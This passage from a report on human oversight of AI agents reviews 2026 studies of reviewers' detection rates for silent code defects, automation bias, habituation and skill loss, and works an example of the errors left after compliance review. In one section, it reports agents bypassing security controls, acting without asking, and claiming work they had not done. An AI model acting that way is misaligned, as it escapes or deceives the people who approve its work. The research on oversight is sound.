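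The samples are small, so the true catch rate could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. Participants also only had to say whether an answer was right and didn't have to fix it, so the catch rate isn't quite a detection rate.

### Silent defects in code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, did ask people to correct what they found. Their 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied tests in two others, and had a silent defect that those tests didn't reveal in the remaining two. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

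Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, a detection rate of 39%. The rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. In the easiest task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund exposed the error, because the balance should have been zero, but rerunning the supplied example did not.

Most participants did try to check the code. They went beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but often looked in the wrong place:

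| What happened in the 43 cases where the defect remained | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Examined a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that slower review catches more errors.

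The 39% may not carry over to ordinary work. Four of the six tasks contained a defect, which may have made participants unusually suspicious. On the other hand, one participant admitted to trying less hard because the tasks seemed unimportant.

People outside programming also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors. The experts seldom changed their own ratings, so missing an error in the AI's rating didn't necessarily mislead them.

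### Automation bias, habituation and loss of skill

Over-reliance on the machine, or automation bias, explains some of these misses. In the first web-agent study, one participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided "I'm just gonna trust it". In the second, participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Participants judged only 39% of the wrong answers correctly with a display that emphasised the process, compared with 65% with one that emphasised the task's requirements. The two displays came with different questions, which may account for some of the gap.

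The coding participants were also too confident. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. But overconfidence isn't necessarily automation bias. Neither experiment had people check the same work without knowing it came from an AI, so some participants may have found the errors hard to spot regardless of the source.

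Habituation means checking less carefully after a run of good results. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When they completed one correct task in between, they fixed one of 11 (9%). Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive because the second group had only six people. Overall, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%). If the effect is real, it is a serious problem for approval before release, because an officer may approve dozens of correct reports between two wrong ones.

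Reviewers may also lose the skill to check an agent's work when the agent does most of it. Dissanayake and colleagues trace this concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". She argued that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in when the machine fails. In the interviews before the experiment, one person said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI wrote all their code.

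That is self-report, and the experiment didn't follow anyone long enough to measure a decline. More skilled programmers did fix more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and a difference between people doesn't prove that using an agent makes any one person worse. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so practice at delegating doesn't seem to replace knowledge of the work.

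### Where supervision breaks down in everyday use

Laboratory participants know that someone wants them to check the agent's work. To study failures outside the laboratory, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about agents for *Babysitting AI Agents* and sorted the failures users described into 23 types. They then asked 73 experienced users to each rate five of these types for severity and for how easy they would be to notice.

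Users expected the failures they considered more serious to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. These failures included bypassing security controls, taking consequential actions without asking, and reporting work the agent hadn't done. One user found that the agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after claiming to have updated them all.

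False reports of this kind undermine approval because an officer who reads only the agent's summary will approve work that doesn't exist. An agent that fails to ask undermines modes in which a person approves only the actions it flags as consequential. Reading the summary more carefully doesn't solve either problem. One user responded by inspecting the actual changes before accepting them, which is a better check.

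These ratings are perceptions and don't measure how often people catch each failure. Users can't report failures they never noticed, and even those they had noticed were hard to recall. When asked for an example at the start, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure, and together they named 14 of the 23 types. After they read example scenarios, each type was familiar to at least some participants from their own experience. A firm that asks its staff to remember an agent's mistakes will therefore get an incomplete list.

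Constant supervision can also take more time than it saves. One Reddit user wrote that doing a job while watching the agent took several times longer than doing it alone.

People can also choose poorly what to delegate. *Delegating or Doing?* gave 73 students 16 tasks in a web application for managing posts and users. Some students had no AI assistant, some could use one freely, and the rest were told to rely on it as much as possible. Students with an assistant sent it about 0.39 messages per task for reading records, the same number for deleting them, and 0.25 for updating them. They showed no clear sign of using it less for the riskier operations.

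The differences between operations weren't statistically significant, so the paper calls the result inconclusive. A count of messages also can't show whether students were more careful when they asked the assistant to delete something. The effect of individual differences was clearer, accounting for about half the variation in use. If an organisation leaves the choice to its staff, two people with the same task may in effect work in different collaboration modes. The paper recommends building confirmation steps and previews into the assistant instead of relying on users to restrain themselves. It didn't measure whether students noticed the assistant's errors. The assistant didn't save them a significant amount of time.

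### When review works

Review can work well when the reviewer has evidence that would expose the mistake. In the coding experiment, participants produced such evidence in 35 cases and fixed the defect in 26 of them (74%). In the other 36 cases, they fixed it in only two (6%). Better programmers may have been more likely to run the right test, so the evidence may not account for the whole difference. But the gap is so large that what people check probably matters more than how many checks they make.

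*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an even sharper split in reviews of briefs that contained a wrong figure. All 20 reviews that looked up a line exposing the error corrected it, and all 16 errors that got through came from reviews that never looked at such a line. The reviewers appear to have been AI models, so this isn't evidence about people, but the mechanism is the same. A compliance officer would do better to compare figures with the trading records than to read the agent's account of where they came from. Radiologists in MASAI could similarly check the mammogram itself.

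Review also works better when errors are easy to see. The coding participants readily identified defects that made the supplied tests fail. This helps only if the tests cover what matters. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers who struggle to review an agent's code sometimes treat test results as a guarantee that the code is correct. Similarly, the web-agent participants often checked the arithmetic, where the right answer was clear, and missed errors elsewhere.

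Reviewers can also contribute knowledge that the agent lacks. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a person working with several AI agents on three X-ray experiments. Between 8% and 18% of all corrections came from the person catching errors in others' work, so the agents caught most of the errors found. But the agents often found problems through code and logs, while the person often found ones that required scientific judgement or a look at the plotted results. These percentages aren't detection rates, because they leave out the errors that nobody caught.

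Feedback may also improve review. The coding participants saw their results halfway through the experiment. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before that and 51% afterwards. They checked beyond the required tests equally often in both halves but recognised defects better in the second. Some of the improvement may have come from practice or from realising that the tasks contained traps. A firm that already plants errors to measure its reviewers could, with little extra work, show them which ones they missed.

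### What a 39% detection rate leaves behind

Suppose an agent gets 5% of 1,000 compliance reports wrong, and an officer checks every report but catches only 39% of the errors, as the coding participants did. If the officer never spoils a correct report, the remaining-error formula gives

0.05 × (1 − 0.39) = 0.0305, or about 3%

The officer corrects about 20 of the 50 wrong reports and releases the other 30. An auditor who checked a random 39% of the reports and caught every error in them would leave the same number of errors. If the officer's detection rate were 8%, as in the hardest coding task, 46 wrong reports would remain, compared with 12 or 13 at the 75% rate from the easiest task.

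The officer will probably reject some correct reports too. With the usual log, the web-agent participants caught 54% of the wrong answers and rejected 8% of the correct ones, though the 8% is a very rough estimate because it comes from only two rejections. At those rates, the officer would reject about 27 wrong reports and 79 correct ones, so roughly three quarters of the rejected reports would be correct. If the officer introduced errors into more than 27 of those 79 correct reports while trying to fix them, there would be more wrong reports after the review than before it.
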